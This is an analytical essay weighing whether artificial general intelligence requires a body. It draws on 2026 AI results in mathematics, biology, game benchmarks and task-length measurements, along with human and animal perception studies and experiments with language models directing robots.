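FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems whose answers are known to their writers and can be checked by a program. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best system solved about 5%. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, after which Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores aren't exactly comparable, because Epoch had meanwhile corrected the set, which now has 43 problems instead of 50. The result counts against the idea that advanced reasoning needs a body, but it is weak evidence about original work because the answers were already known.

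Epoch's 68 Erdős problems test originality because all of them were unsolved in August. The mathematician Thomas Bloom picked problems whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes the official run, in which five models each had one attempt per problem, with at most $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. Astra solved two problems and the other four models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved three more. All the attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per problem solved.

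Epoch AI reports that the number of solved problems had risen to 17 by 29 October, many of them through a single release by OpenAI. That count includes solutions by anyone using any method, so it doesn't show how many attempts failed. The official score of two can miss correct solutions, because a solution counts only if the model also writes it out in Lean. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because the Lean version had to derive a deep result that the prose version could cite.

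#### The October manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%. If these claims hold up, OpenAI's unreleased model fully solved roughly 6% of the about 4,000 problems it was given. Only 21% of the results are counterexamples, which a program can sometimes find by trying many candidates, whereas a general proof needs an argument that covers every case.

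The extent of human contribution is harder to determine. For an earlier set of results, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credits the mathematical arguments to the AI and says that staff helped prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs. For the October release, OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT replied that people should treat this as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results.

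Several mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of the problems itself, because they doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of such specific questions (Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026)). If they are right, the model contributed questions as well as answers, but its success rate would mean less, because a model that picks its own questions can favour those it already has a method for.

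#### What outsiders have checked

Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, and it revised 14 others. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 papers in number theory, his own field, and found only seven relevant and one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Leech and colleagues put the share of results with a complete Lean proof at 42%, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts it at about a third. Sutherland expects most of the proofs to be correct or repairable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

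Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement written in the code, but people must still check that this is the statement announced. On 26 October OpenAI claimed that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework that underlies particle physics. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, report that the first formal theorem was slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The submission passed the stronger tests they devised, but they also found that it did not properly credit earlier work. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a much harsher post on Peter Woit's blog, calls OpenAI's physics claims a publicity stunt and finds few of the new ideas that the subject needs.

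The most thoroughly checked result of the year is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which states that all nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have real part ½. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies both the proof and the statement. Independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code exactly matches the one in Mathlib, the standard Lean library, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof.

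But Alpöge also worked on the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes a note in which he wrote, "This time Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," which suggests that he contributed a good deal before that. The proof is strong evidence of what people and Claude can do together, but weaker evidence about disembodied systems, because an embodied person contributed to it.

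A result from OpenAI's October release is a cleaner case, though a less important theorem. It rules out zeros with real part above 7/8, where earlier mathematicians had excluded only a thin, narrowing region. Someone outside OpenAI has replicated the Lean check, and the formal statement is only nine lines long, so there is little room for a mismatch. But OpenAI says this proof did not come from its standard procedure, so its remark about single prompts may not apply.

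#### Which version of the claim this hurts

The mathematical results are strong evidence against the view that original proofs need insight from bodily experience. They are weaker evidence against Pothos and Widdows's claim that embodiment is essential for complex scientific theories, because solving a problem someone has posed is different from building a theory. Kanan, who expects language models only to mix old ideas, could point out that the zeta paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Yet the mathematician Frank Calegari wrote that nobody had imagined a proof of this result that didn't also prove the Riemann hypothesis. If a system can find such a proof by mixing old ideas, being limited to mixing them doesn't restrict it much in mathematics.

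There is also a dispute about whether the ideas came from the systems. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* gives OpenAI's figures of 88 hours to find the solution and 17 more to formalise and verify it. Mathematicians believe the proof is correct, but NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) notes that people were already closing in on a solution. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who were working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied it.

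Several mathematicians told NPR that they had learned very little from the 166-page paper. A cognitive AGI would have to explain proofs so that others can build on them, because that is an intellectual task too. But nobody has given a reason to think a body would make such papers clearer.

### Experiments in biology and in software

Experimental science involves having an idea, designing an experiment to test it, and carrying out that experiment at the bench. A disembodied system by definition can't do the bench work, so the relevant questions are who had the idea and who designed the experiment.

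On 23 September Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a previously unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and chose 20 to examine more closely. One agent noticed a string of short repeats next to two genes, one for a known enzyme and one for an unknown protein. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

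Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says that Claude had "only high-level direction" from the company's scientists. The Claude agents decided which leads to pursue, and people did all the lab work. Nobody yet knows what the enzyme system does, and outside scientists had not reviewed the results when Anthropic announced them. On Anthropic's account, then, the agents noticed something odd and judged that it deserved attention. That is often the hard part of a biological discovery, but it is less than finding out how a system works.

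A researcher at the University of Copenhagen disputes even that much. He says his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that Anthropic's discovery matched its work, which casts doubt on whether Claude made the discovery independently (The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). A Stanford team had also independently described a comparable but distinct system. If Claude found the repeats without help, the case is modest evidence against the version of the claim in which ideas about living things come from handling them. If Claude drew on what the Copenhagen team had told it, the case shows only that it can recognise a good idea that a human researcher already had.

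AI research is a useful comparison because it requires no laboratory work. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result.

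These failures do little to support the claim that AGI requires embodiment. The agents could run every experiment in the study on a computer, so the lack of a body is an unlikely explanation. They fell short on the judgement needed to turn working code into a convincing paper. A defender of the claim could say that such judgement depends on having lived in the physical world, but would then have to explain why that experience is needed to assess a machine-learning result and not to find a zero-free region of the zeta function. The study is weak evidence either way, because it covered only two papers and its judges had their own answers to the same questions.

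### Learning an unfamiliar world by acting in it

Paolo and colleagues expect an agent to learn causes by changing something and seeing what follows. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests this ability in software with small games on a coloured grid. The games come without instructions, so a player has to try moves, work out what each one does, infer what counts as winning and plan how to win. Later levels add complications, so a player who found a winning sequence by chance gets stuck. People can solve all the games. The score depends on how many actions a system uses compared with people, which penalises blind trial and error.

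The best frontier model scored about 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 when ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. On 3 September, ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

The model was the same both times, but the *harness* differed. A harness is the software that shows the model each screen, passes on its moves and determines how much of the earlier play it can still consult. The model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which treats every company's model alike, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for managing a model's context. Context is the material available to the model at a given moment, and managing it well helps in a long game because a model that loses track of what it learned earlier has to learn it again.

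ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure, and it is the right one for comparing Astra with other models. But the 99.9% is at least as relevant to the claim that AGI requires embodiment, because a model with a well-designed memory still has no body. The better memory raised the score by 37 percentage points. ARC Prize says it isn't claiming Astra is an AGI, and small games with fixed rules are far simpler than a kitchen.

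Some of the games involve steering a figure around the grid, which raises the same difficulty as the Atari test in Metaculus' question. Counting that figure as a simulated body would make the result consistent with the claim, but a few coloured squares would then be enough to meet the requirement. Someone who requires friction, weight and limbs can't count the figure as a body, so for them the result is evidence against the view that learning by experiment requires such things. The result fits View 2 best, because the games provide the kind of consistent digital interaction that Ma and Narayanan thought could be enough.

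### Planning over hours and days

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve to each model's results, showing how the chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a person two hours, however long the model takes.

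METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reported a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

METR can't say how much longer, because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If a model passes most of the longest tasks in the set, METR can't reliably estimate the task length at which the model's success rate drops to half. The estimates also depend on how METR fits the curve, and a correction in March 2026 lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. A 50% success rate would be unacceptable in many jobs.

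Tan and Jaiswal argued that high-level planning can't be cleanly separated from the body that carries out the plan. If that applies to all planning, METR's results are hard to reconcile with it, since a long software task involves choosing an approach, noticing that it has failed and starting again. The results have little bearing on the argument about routes and headroom, because METR's tasks don't involve moving through physical space. They are therefore relevant to cognitive AGI, and mainly to work done at a computer.

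### Does a body simply matter least here?

A defender of the necessity claim can accept all of this and reply, as with the unit distance result, that a body matters least in mathematics and code. On this view, systems without bodies will start to struggle when the work depends on how physical things and people behave.

The reply is reasonable, but not everyone who stresses the body can use it. George Lakoff and Rafael Núñez argued in *Where Mathematics Comes From* (2000) that people build mathematics out of bodily experience, for instance by understanding sets as containers and numbers as points along a path. Their theory is about human mathematics, and a machine might do mathematics some other way. But anyone who used the theory to argue that machines would need bodies to do original mathematics can no longer do so.

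Retreating to a more modest version of the claim has a cost, which a made-up example can show. Suppose that before 2026 someone gave the necessity claim a probability of 50%, made up of 20% for a strong version, on which original mathematics needs a body, and 30% for a modest version that exempts formal fields. Suppose also that the year's mathematics had a probability of 2% if the strong version was true, 50% if the modest one was, and 60% if neither was. The probability of the claim after seeing the results is

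(0.2 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.34.

The probability of the modest version rises slightly, from 30% to 33%, but that of the strong version falls nearly to zero, so belief in the claim as a whole drops from 50% to 34%. A defender who had always held the modest version would barely need to change their mind, but one who adopts it now can't keep the confidence that came from the strong version.

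A competing explanation for why mathematics and code came first is that checking an attempt in either is fast and takes little compute. Lean can check a proof and tests can check a program, so a model can make millions of attempts in training and learn from each one. This explanation doesn't involve bodies, and it predicts a different pattern of successes than the embodiment claim does.

Tasks for which the explanations predict different results can help tell them apart. Judging whether a machine-learning paper is convincing needs no body, but no program can reliably check the answer. Designing a bridge in a good physics simulator involves weight and materials, but the feedback is quick. Disembodied systems should do well on the papers and badly on the bridges if they need a body, and the reverse if they need feedback. The two rejected papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues fit the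 feedback explanation better, but they are very little evidence.

### A result that would be hard to reconcile with the claim

The hardest test of the modest version would be in an experimental field such as cell biology or materials chemistry, where progress depends on noticing how physical things behave. Suppose a disembodied system ran a laboratory for several years. The system would choose the questions, design each experiment, write the instructions and decide what to do after a failure. Technicians would only carry out the instructions and send back measurements and photographs. If the lab steadily made discoveries that other labs could reproduce, at about the rate of good human-led labs with the same budget, it would be very hard to maintain that scientific ability requires a body.

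It would be hard to ensure that the technicians only carry out instructions. A good technician will quietly throw away a cloudy tube or fix a foolish instruction, and each time a person with years of bodily experience has done some of the thinking. The lab would need to record every departure from the instructions, and it could rotate technicians who don't know what the experiment is for. Outside auditors would need access to the training data, to check that none of it came from robots or simulated bodies, and to the system's inputs, to avoid another dispute like the one with Copenhagen. The enzyme work falls well short of this standard because it offers a single finding, of unknown function, and its independence is contested.

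Systems without bodies would have to succeed repeatedly to provide evidence against the claim that AGI requires embodiment, because a single discovery could be luck or an idea borrowed from someone's notes. Their successes would also have to include some new explanations, such as what a poorly understood protein does and why, since finding unusual patterns in a database is closer to what these systems can already do.

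A defender might answer that the technicians' bodies served as the system's body all along. That has some force against the claim that a system needs no body *during use*, since the experiments could not be done without someone's hands. It is a much weaker defence of the claim that a system needs a body during training, because the system would already have been able to plan experiments when it arrived at the lab, without having had a body of its own. If a system counts as embodied because people follow its instructions, then so does every chatbot that has talked someone through changing a tyre.

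## What can be learned about the physical world without acting in it

An AI system that ran a laboratory by directing people would need to know what happens when they heat, tip or drop things. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in January 2022, Yann LeCun argued that some physical knowledge can't be learned from text. His example was that if you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves too. He called this completely obvious to a person, but said, "There's no text in the world, I believe, that explains this." He concluded that a model trained on text would never learn it, even if it was as powerful as "your GPT 5000".

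### The object on the table

This prediction was unusually definite for this debate, and it failed quickly. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the model handled such questions easily.

GPT-4 is an imperfect test of LeCun's prediction that a model would never learn the answer from text alone, because OpenAI built GPT-4 to take images as well. Still photographs probably didn't supply the answer, though, since they don't show what happens when someone pushes a table. GPT-4 could also have memorized the answer. LeCun's remark explains what happens to the object, and a model could have learned it from a transcript of the interview once transcripts were online.

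More likely, ordinary writing already contained the answer. Text seldom states the rule, but it describes many events that follow it, such as a waiter stumbling and the glasses falling with the tray.

One correct answer doesn't show how far this knowledge extends, so a better test would vary the situation. If someone slowly pushes a table, a book on it moves too, but a marble may roll off the back. If someone whips away a tablecloth, the dishes on it can stay where they are. A model that has only learned that objects move with the surface beneath them will be right about the book but wrong about the dishes.

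The episode refutes the claim that text lacks this kind of knowledge. It doesn't refute LeCun's broader claim that text contains only a tiny part of what a system needs to know about the world, because the fact about the table could belong to that part.

LeCun's calculation about the optic nerve also has little bearing on whether AGI needs a body, because he was contrasting text mainly with vision. In the same conversation he said that babies learn how the world works mostly by observation, since they can hardly act in their first months, and that YouTube probably has enough material for a machine to learn what a cat knows. But he made an exception for causes, arguing that a system has to act and see what follows in order to predict the results of its own actions. He considered whether it could watch others act instead, but thought it would then need some built-in way of recognising that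 others are like itself, and he didn't know how to give a machine that. LeCun was therefore closer to View 1 on causes than his calculation suggests.

He still holds the general claim. Gamble quotes him in *AI for the Real World* as saying that language models work well when the reasoning consists of manipulating symbols, but that for everyday common sense and planning "they're just never going to get there". It is hard to say which result would prove this version wrong, because it has no example as definite as the table.

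### What language models recover about perception

Researchers can learn more by comparing a model's concepts with people's across a whole domain, such as colour. Most people judge orange to be closer to red than to blue, and colour scientists have used such judgements to make a map on which colours that look more different are further apart. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, so one can calculate the distances between colour words and map them too. Abdou and colleagues (2021) compared the two maps for models such as BERT, which had learned only from text. The maps lined up, more closely for warm colours than for cool ones, even though, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the models had never seen a colour.

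*Agentic Large Language Models* also describes an experiment by Patel and Pavlick (2022), who gave GPT-3 a few examples of direction words such as "left" in a small grid world written out as text. The largest version of GPT-3 could then often use related words, such as "right", without being shown examples of them, but smaller models struggled.

This result is relevant to Harnad's Chinese dictionary argument. If text gives a model the pattern that a language and its world share, a few labelled examples may be enough to connect that pattern to the world. If so, the model would need much less grounding than Harnad suggests.

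Colour and direction are favourable cases because both have a simple geometry. Xu and colleagues (2025), writing in *Nature Human Behaviour*, tested a much wider range of concepts, using about 4,400 words that people had already rated in two large surveys, with 829 and 3,500 participants. Some of the ratings had no direct connection to the senses or to movement, such as how pleasant the thing a word refers to is. Others measured how strongly people experience it through sight, touch or smell, or how much they use their hands, feet or mouth in dealing with it. Xu and colleagues asked several language models the same questions and compared their answers with people's.

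The models agreed with people closely on the ratings that didn't involve the senses or movement, less closely on the sensory ones, and least on those about movement. View 1 would predict that order. But models trained on images as well as text agreed with people more closely on the dimensions related to vision. This is some evidence for View 2, because data from a missing sense filled part of the gap without the model needing a body.

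The comparison is imperfect because models with visual training, such as GPT-4, were also newer than those without it and probably better in other ways. The next step is to test whether robot data closes the gap in the ratings about movement. If video of people walking and throwing closed it just as well, the study would no longer favour View 1.

It is also unclear how much such ratings reveal about physical knowledge. A model may disagree with most people about how much dancing involves the torso and still correctly predict what happens when a dancer slips. It could also reproduce the average rating for "kick" without being able to predict where a kicked ball will go.

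*Agentic Large Language Models* collects further evidence that what models learn from text can be brittle. GPT-4 correctly decoded messages in a simple cipher 51% of the time when the solution was a likely sentence, but only 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one. Some models could name a celebrity's parent but could not name the celebrity when given the parent. Others correctly defined an ABAB rhyme scheme but failed to write one. These failures fit Spiegel's suspicion that language models depend on many shortcuts. But they are poor evidence that the models needed bodies, since decoding a cipher takes no physical experience.

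A more relevant test is INTUIT, by Prunty, O'Flynn and colleagues, which consists of questions about short stories that call for physical or social common sense. A program generates the stories, which makes it harder to succeed by remembering old test items. The 147 people who took the test generally did better than the four OpenAI models, especially on questions about what objects are for and what someone intends. However, three of the four models were small "mini" versions, and all are well over a year old. The result is evidence that those models had not yet gained human-level common sense from text and images, but it is weak evidence about current models.

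### People and animals with limited senses or movement

If acting and sensing are necessary for physical knowledge, people who lack a sense or a limb should have gaps in that knowledge. At Johns Hopkins University, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked 20 adults born blind and two groups of sighted adults to order animals by size and height and to sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. The blind and sighted participants largely agreed on everything except colour.

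This is surprising if blind people learn about appearance by remembering descriptions, because sighted people found colour the easiest feature to put into words. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly work out what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. For example, a bat is a mammal, so it probably has fur, and it flies, so it is probably shaped more like a bird.

In a later study (2021), the group found that blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow, but understood colour in much the same way. Blind and sighted people both expected two bananas or two stop signs to match in colour more often than two cars, and gave similar explanations. Blind people seem to have learned the reasons from language better than the isolated facts. People often suspect that language models do the opposite and learn the facts but miss the reasons.

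LeCun argues that vision gives a child far more data than text can. In IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, he says that blind children get a comparable amount through touch. Touch can explain how a blind child knows the shape of a cat. It explains less convincingly how she knows the shape of a giraffe, and it can't explain why she expects stop signs to be the same color as each other.

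Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza (2016) tested the idea that we understand other people's movements by simulating them in our own motor system. In eight experiments, they asked people born with missing or severely shortened arms to recognise, predict and remember arm and hand movements. Performance varied somewhat among these participants, but on the whole they did as well as people with typical arms. A person can therefore understand a movement such as a throw without ever having been able to make it, which counts against the view that knowledge of an action comes from performing it. However, the participants had watched other people make such movements all their lives.

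Helen Keller, the American author who was deaf and blind, comes up most often in arguments about AI. In 2021 the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas cited the education of deaf-blind children while considering whether an AI could learn from language without a body. In *What's Stopping Us Achieving Artificial General Intelligence?*, Efimov, Dubrovsky and Matveev reply that Keller didn't lose her sight and hearing until she was 19 months old, and that her education depended on the senses she still had. In *The Next AI Race Exposes the Limits of Language*, Thorbecke (2026) recalls how Keller learned the word "water". Her teacher spelled it into her palm while Keller felt "a wonderful cool something" flowing over her hand.

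Efimov and colleagues also describe a Soviet case that seemed to be a cleaner test. Four pupils of a boarding school for deaf-blind children in Zagorsk graduated in psychology from Moscow State University. Soviet accounts claimed that all four had been deaf and blind from birth and had no mental life at all before their teachers began work. It later emerged that they had lost their sight and hearing late enough to have learned to speak first. Two could still hear a little and two could still see a little, enough to get around the city by public transport. (Dubrovsky was a leading critic of the official story at the time, so he isn't a neutral witness.)

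#### The passenger kitten again

Held and Hein's kitten experiment is the best evidence that watching is not enough to learn about the physical world. In one test, a sheet of glass lay partly over a shallow surface and partly over a deep drop. The kittens that had moved the carousel by walking stepped onto the shallow side, while the kittens that had ridden in it showed no preference.

LeCun often argues the opposite with the example of a learner driver, who knows without trying it that turning the wheel towards a cliff would end badly. He attributes this knowledge to a model of the world built up mostly by observation. The kitten experiment suggests that some of that observation must include the effects of one's own movements. But since the passenger kittens caught up so quickly, they may have needed only to connect what they saw with how they moved.

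#### Nobody in these studies lacked a body

All of these people and animals had bodies that they could move and feel. The blind participants had walked, reached and handled things since infancy, and the participants without typical arms could see and could move their heads. Keller had touch, smell, taste and 19 months of ordinary childhood. Even the passenger kitten spent only about three hours a day on the carousel and the rest with its mother in the dark, where it could move freely but couldn't see the results of its movements.

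The studies therefore show that people can do without one channel at a time, but not that anyone could do without all of them at once. Touch may make up for missing vision, and vision for missing arms, but nobody has observed a person with neither vision nor touch nor movement from birth.

Each person also starts with a brain that evolved in creatures with bodies. Efimov and colleagues stress that deaf-blind children inherit a disposition to learn language, which helps explain how they do so much with so little input. Thorbecke cites fossil research that found dexterity and brain size grew together during primate evolution. If genes encode some of what a person would otherwise have to learn, a newborn has less to learn than a network that starts from random numbers. But the network can learn from the writing and video of millions of people, which no newborn can do.

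The human evidence counts strongly against narrow claims, such as that people must see to understand colour or have hands to understand throwing. It counts only slightly against the claim that AGI requires embodiment, because a body could be necessary even if no particular part of it is.

### Learning mostly by watching

Researchers can have a machine see an enormous amount and do nothing, an experiment that would be unthinkable with children. A team at Meta that included LeCun tried something close to this with V-JEPA 2 (Assran and colleagues, 2025), a network trained on more than a million hours of internet video and a million images. The network sees a clip with parts missing and predicts an abstract summary of each missing part instead of every pixel, so it can ignore details such as how individual leaves flutter.

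This stage teaches the network how scenes usually change but not what a robot's own commands will do. The researchers therefore trained a second network on less than 62 hours of video of robot arms and a record of the arms' movements. It learned to predict the next state of the scene from the current state and a movement. There was more than 16,000 times as much internet video as robot video.

To act, the system receives a photograph of the goal, such as a cup in a new place. It predicts where many possible sequences of movements would lead, picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the photograph, carries out its first step and plans again. LeCun had described this method to Fridman in 2022 and said that engineers have used it since the 1960s, for example to plan the paths of rockets. Those engineers wrote their models of the world by hand, and the new part is that this system learns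 its model mostly from video.

The researchers used V-JEPA 2 to control robot arms in two laboratories from which they had collected no training data. Meta reported that it picked up unfamiliar objects and put them in the right place in 65% to 80% of attempts. A household robot would need to be far more capable, but this is good evidence that such a system can learn most of what it needs to know about moving objects by watching.

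The 62 hours make the result harder to classify. A defender of View 1 can say that they were essential and that the million hours only helped the network learn more from them. But people steered the robot arms during those 62 hours, and V-JEPA 2 learned from the recordings afterwards. Its position was much like the passenger kitten's, except that it also received a record of the steering. This suggests that a learner may need to know which movement came before which change without having to make the movement itself. If so, a defender of View 1 would have to explain why a system must control a body during training when it can study the logs of one that someone else controlled.

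Video alone can also teach some basic physics. Garrido and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier version of the system on pairs of clips, one physically possible and the other impossible, for example because an object vanishes behind a screen. They measured how far each clip departed from the network's predictions. The predictions tended to be further off on the impossible clips, and even networks trained on only a week of unique video did better than chance.

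In June 2025, Meta published IntPhys 2, a harder test of this kind. People were almost always right about which scenes were possible, while most of the models did no better than guessing. The models' physical knowledge was patchy and failed in more complicated scenes, as View 1 predicts. Supporters of View 2 and View 3 can reply that video models were then at an early stage. They will have a good case if, without any training through bodies, scores on such tests rise as quickly as those on ARC-AGI-3 did.

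### When a general model directs a robot

Another way to test what a model has learned without a body is to have it control a robot. In *Embodied GPT-5.1*, Spinelli and Martins (2026) connected GPT-5.1 to a small two-wheeled robot with a camera and asked it to find and touch a plush penguin. After each movement, the robot sent the model a new picture. The model wrote a sentence or two of reasoning and chose a single command to drive forward for some number of seconds, reverse, or turn by some angle. It could also consult all the earlier pictures and its own notes. The robot's electronics ran the motors.

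The model touched the penguin in four of five trials. In the other, the robot got stuck against a table leg, which it couldn't detect because it had no sense of touch. In another five trials, the model had to knock the penguin over. It succeeded twice, failed to find the penguin twice, and once found it but didn't knock it over.

The individual trials are more informative than these small numbers. In one, the robot drove forward 60 cm and the penguin slipped out of view. The model correctly inferred that this movement had put the penguin to its left, and turned 25 degrees that way. In another, it ran into the penguin, backed up 14 cm to see whether the penguin had fallen, saw that it hadn't, and hit it again. But the model often drove forward before it had properly lined up with the target, so it approached in a spiral. Once, when the penguin was out of view to the left, the model mistook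 a distant toy on the right for the target and drove toward it.

Spinelli and Martins conclude that GPT-5.1 has something like a world model and that this challenges the view that developing one requires a body. Their study supports this only weakly, because a simple program that detects penguins and steers towards them might do as well, and they did not compare GPT-5.1 with one. It is also hard for outsiders to verify the claim that GPT-5.1 had no training in simulated environments. If the claim is true, a model that had never had a body could immediately use one, though clumsily, for a simple task, which would have been unlikely if spatial understanding could only develop through movement.

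HomeBody, a project of Stanford University's Movement Lab and Caltech, pairs a newer model with a more capable robot. The Berliner Zeitung reports that GPT-6 Astra directed a Unitree G1, a humanoid about 1.3 metres tall, in a laboratory kitchen that was new to the robot. The robot first explored the room, with Astra deciding where to look, while cameras and a laser scanner measured it. The system then built a simulated copy of the kitchen from these measurements and used it to keep track of things that were out of sight.

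The robot then gathered bags of coffee on the kitchen island and threw away spoiled milk and juice cartons. Later a person asked it to fetch some medicine without saying where it was. The robot searched its stored images, found the right drawer, pulled it open, handed over the tablets and threw away a bad carton. The videos are sped up by as much as 14 times, partly because the robot stands still while Astra, which runs in the cloud, works out what to do next. A demonstration of a few jobs in one kitchen doesn't give a success rate, and the team has yet to release its code.

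#### Choosing the steps and controlling the movement

In HomeBody, Astra picks one of five skills, such as grasping or opening a drawer, and specifies what to use it on and where. A gaming laptop then calculates how the arm should move. If the hand misses, the robot tries a different grip or stands somewhere else. It reports back to Astra for a new plan only if that fails. GPT-5.1 had a similar role. It chose commands such as "turn left 25 degrees", and the robot controlled its wheels.

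The two experiments are therefore evidence about choosing steps. Astra seems to have learned, in training without a body, that tablets are probably in a drawer, that the drawer has to be open before a hand can reach in, and that a spoiled carton belongs in the bin. This is real knowledge of the physical world. Neither experiment shows that a model without a body can learn how hard to squeeze a carton.

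This division is a problem for Tan and Jaiswal's argument that planning can't be separated from the body. HomeBody separates the two with a list of five skills. The separation is incomplete, because Astra needs reports of failures and the scanner supplies the kind of measurements that Tan and Jaiswal thought a planner would need. But a planner can evidently get those measurements from an instrument and doesn't have to learn them by bumping into things.

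People who build robots often make the same distinction. Junghee Ryu, who runs the robotics company RLWRLD, told Thorbecke that language models are very good at understanding their circumstances and planning actions but can't do any job that requires dexterity. He thinks robots' hands and brains will have to develop together and that claims to have reached AGI are premature. His company works on five-fingered hands, so he has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but his description fits HomeBody well. Planning may be all that matters for cognitive AGI, but full-task AGI also needs dexterity.

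The non-profit RoboCurve has compared models on the same robot tasks. Its figures here come from the Berliner Zeitung's summary of a report by the website Ecosistema Startup. Using two robot arms, Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 did so in eight. On a harder task, Astra succeeded in two of 20 attempts.

With 20 attempts each, chance could explain a difference of two or three successes, but it is unlikely to explain a difference of eleven. Both models are general-purpose systems that their makers sell mainly for work on computers. If neither was trained on data from robots, the difference came from other parts of their training, which fits View 3's prediction that better pretrained models will make better robots. The two successes in 20 fit View 1's prediction that such knowledge breaks down when a task gets harder. But a count of successes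 doesn't show whether the model chose the wrong steps or the arms carried out the right steps badly, and only the first would suggest a gap in the model's knowledge.

Engineers can add new skills to HomeBody's list without retraining Astra, which may be its most important feature for forecasts. Robots could then improve through either a better general model or a better set of movements. Even if precise movement can only be learned through a body, builders would need bodily training only for the movements and could use a model without such training for the planning. That would shorten *E*, the wait for AGI by the embodied route, even if AGI does require embodiment.

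## Robots working in homes they have never seen

Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested a test for machine intelligence that people now call the coffee test. A robot must enter an ordinary home it has never seen and make a cup of coffee. It has to find the coffee, a mug and the machine, add water and press the right buttons. Most adults could do this in a stranger's kitchen within minutes.

Unfamiliar homes are harder for robots than familiar rooms, where they can succeed by repeating movements that worked there before. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that an earlier humanoid from Figure moved more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours at a BMW factory. BMW put up extra safety barriers and improved the factory's 5G coverage, which few households would do. Gulf News points out that homes also have beds of different heights,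 towels that vary in size and material, and objects half hidden in unexpected places. A robot that has memorised one kitchen fails when the mugs are in another cupboard, so testing robots in unseen homes helps to distinguish general skill from a memorised routine.

A robot that passed the coffee test could still be far from AGI, since a company could have trained it on ten thousand kitchens and nothing else. The test is more useful for the embodiment debate if we also know what the robot learned from.

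### How the robots learn

The San Francisco company Physical Intelligence builds vision-language-action models, and Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, explain how it trained a recent one. They started with Gemma 3, a model with four billion parameters that Google had already trained on images and text. Such a model can recognise a mug but can't pick one up. They added a smaller network that outputs movements and trained the two together on recordings of robots. Each recording contains the camera images, the positions of the robot's joints, an instruction such as "clean up the kitchen", and the movements that followed. Training adjusts the model to make

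log P(next movements | recent images and joint positions, instruction)

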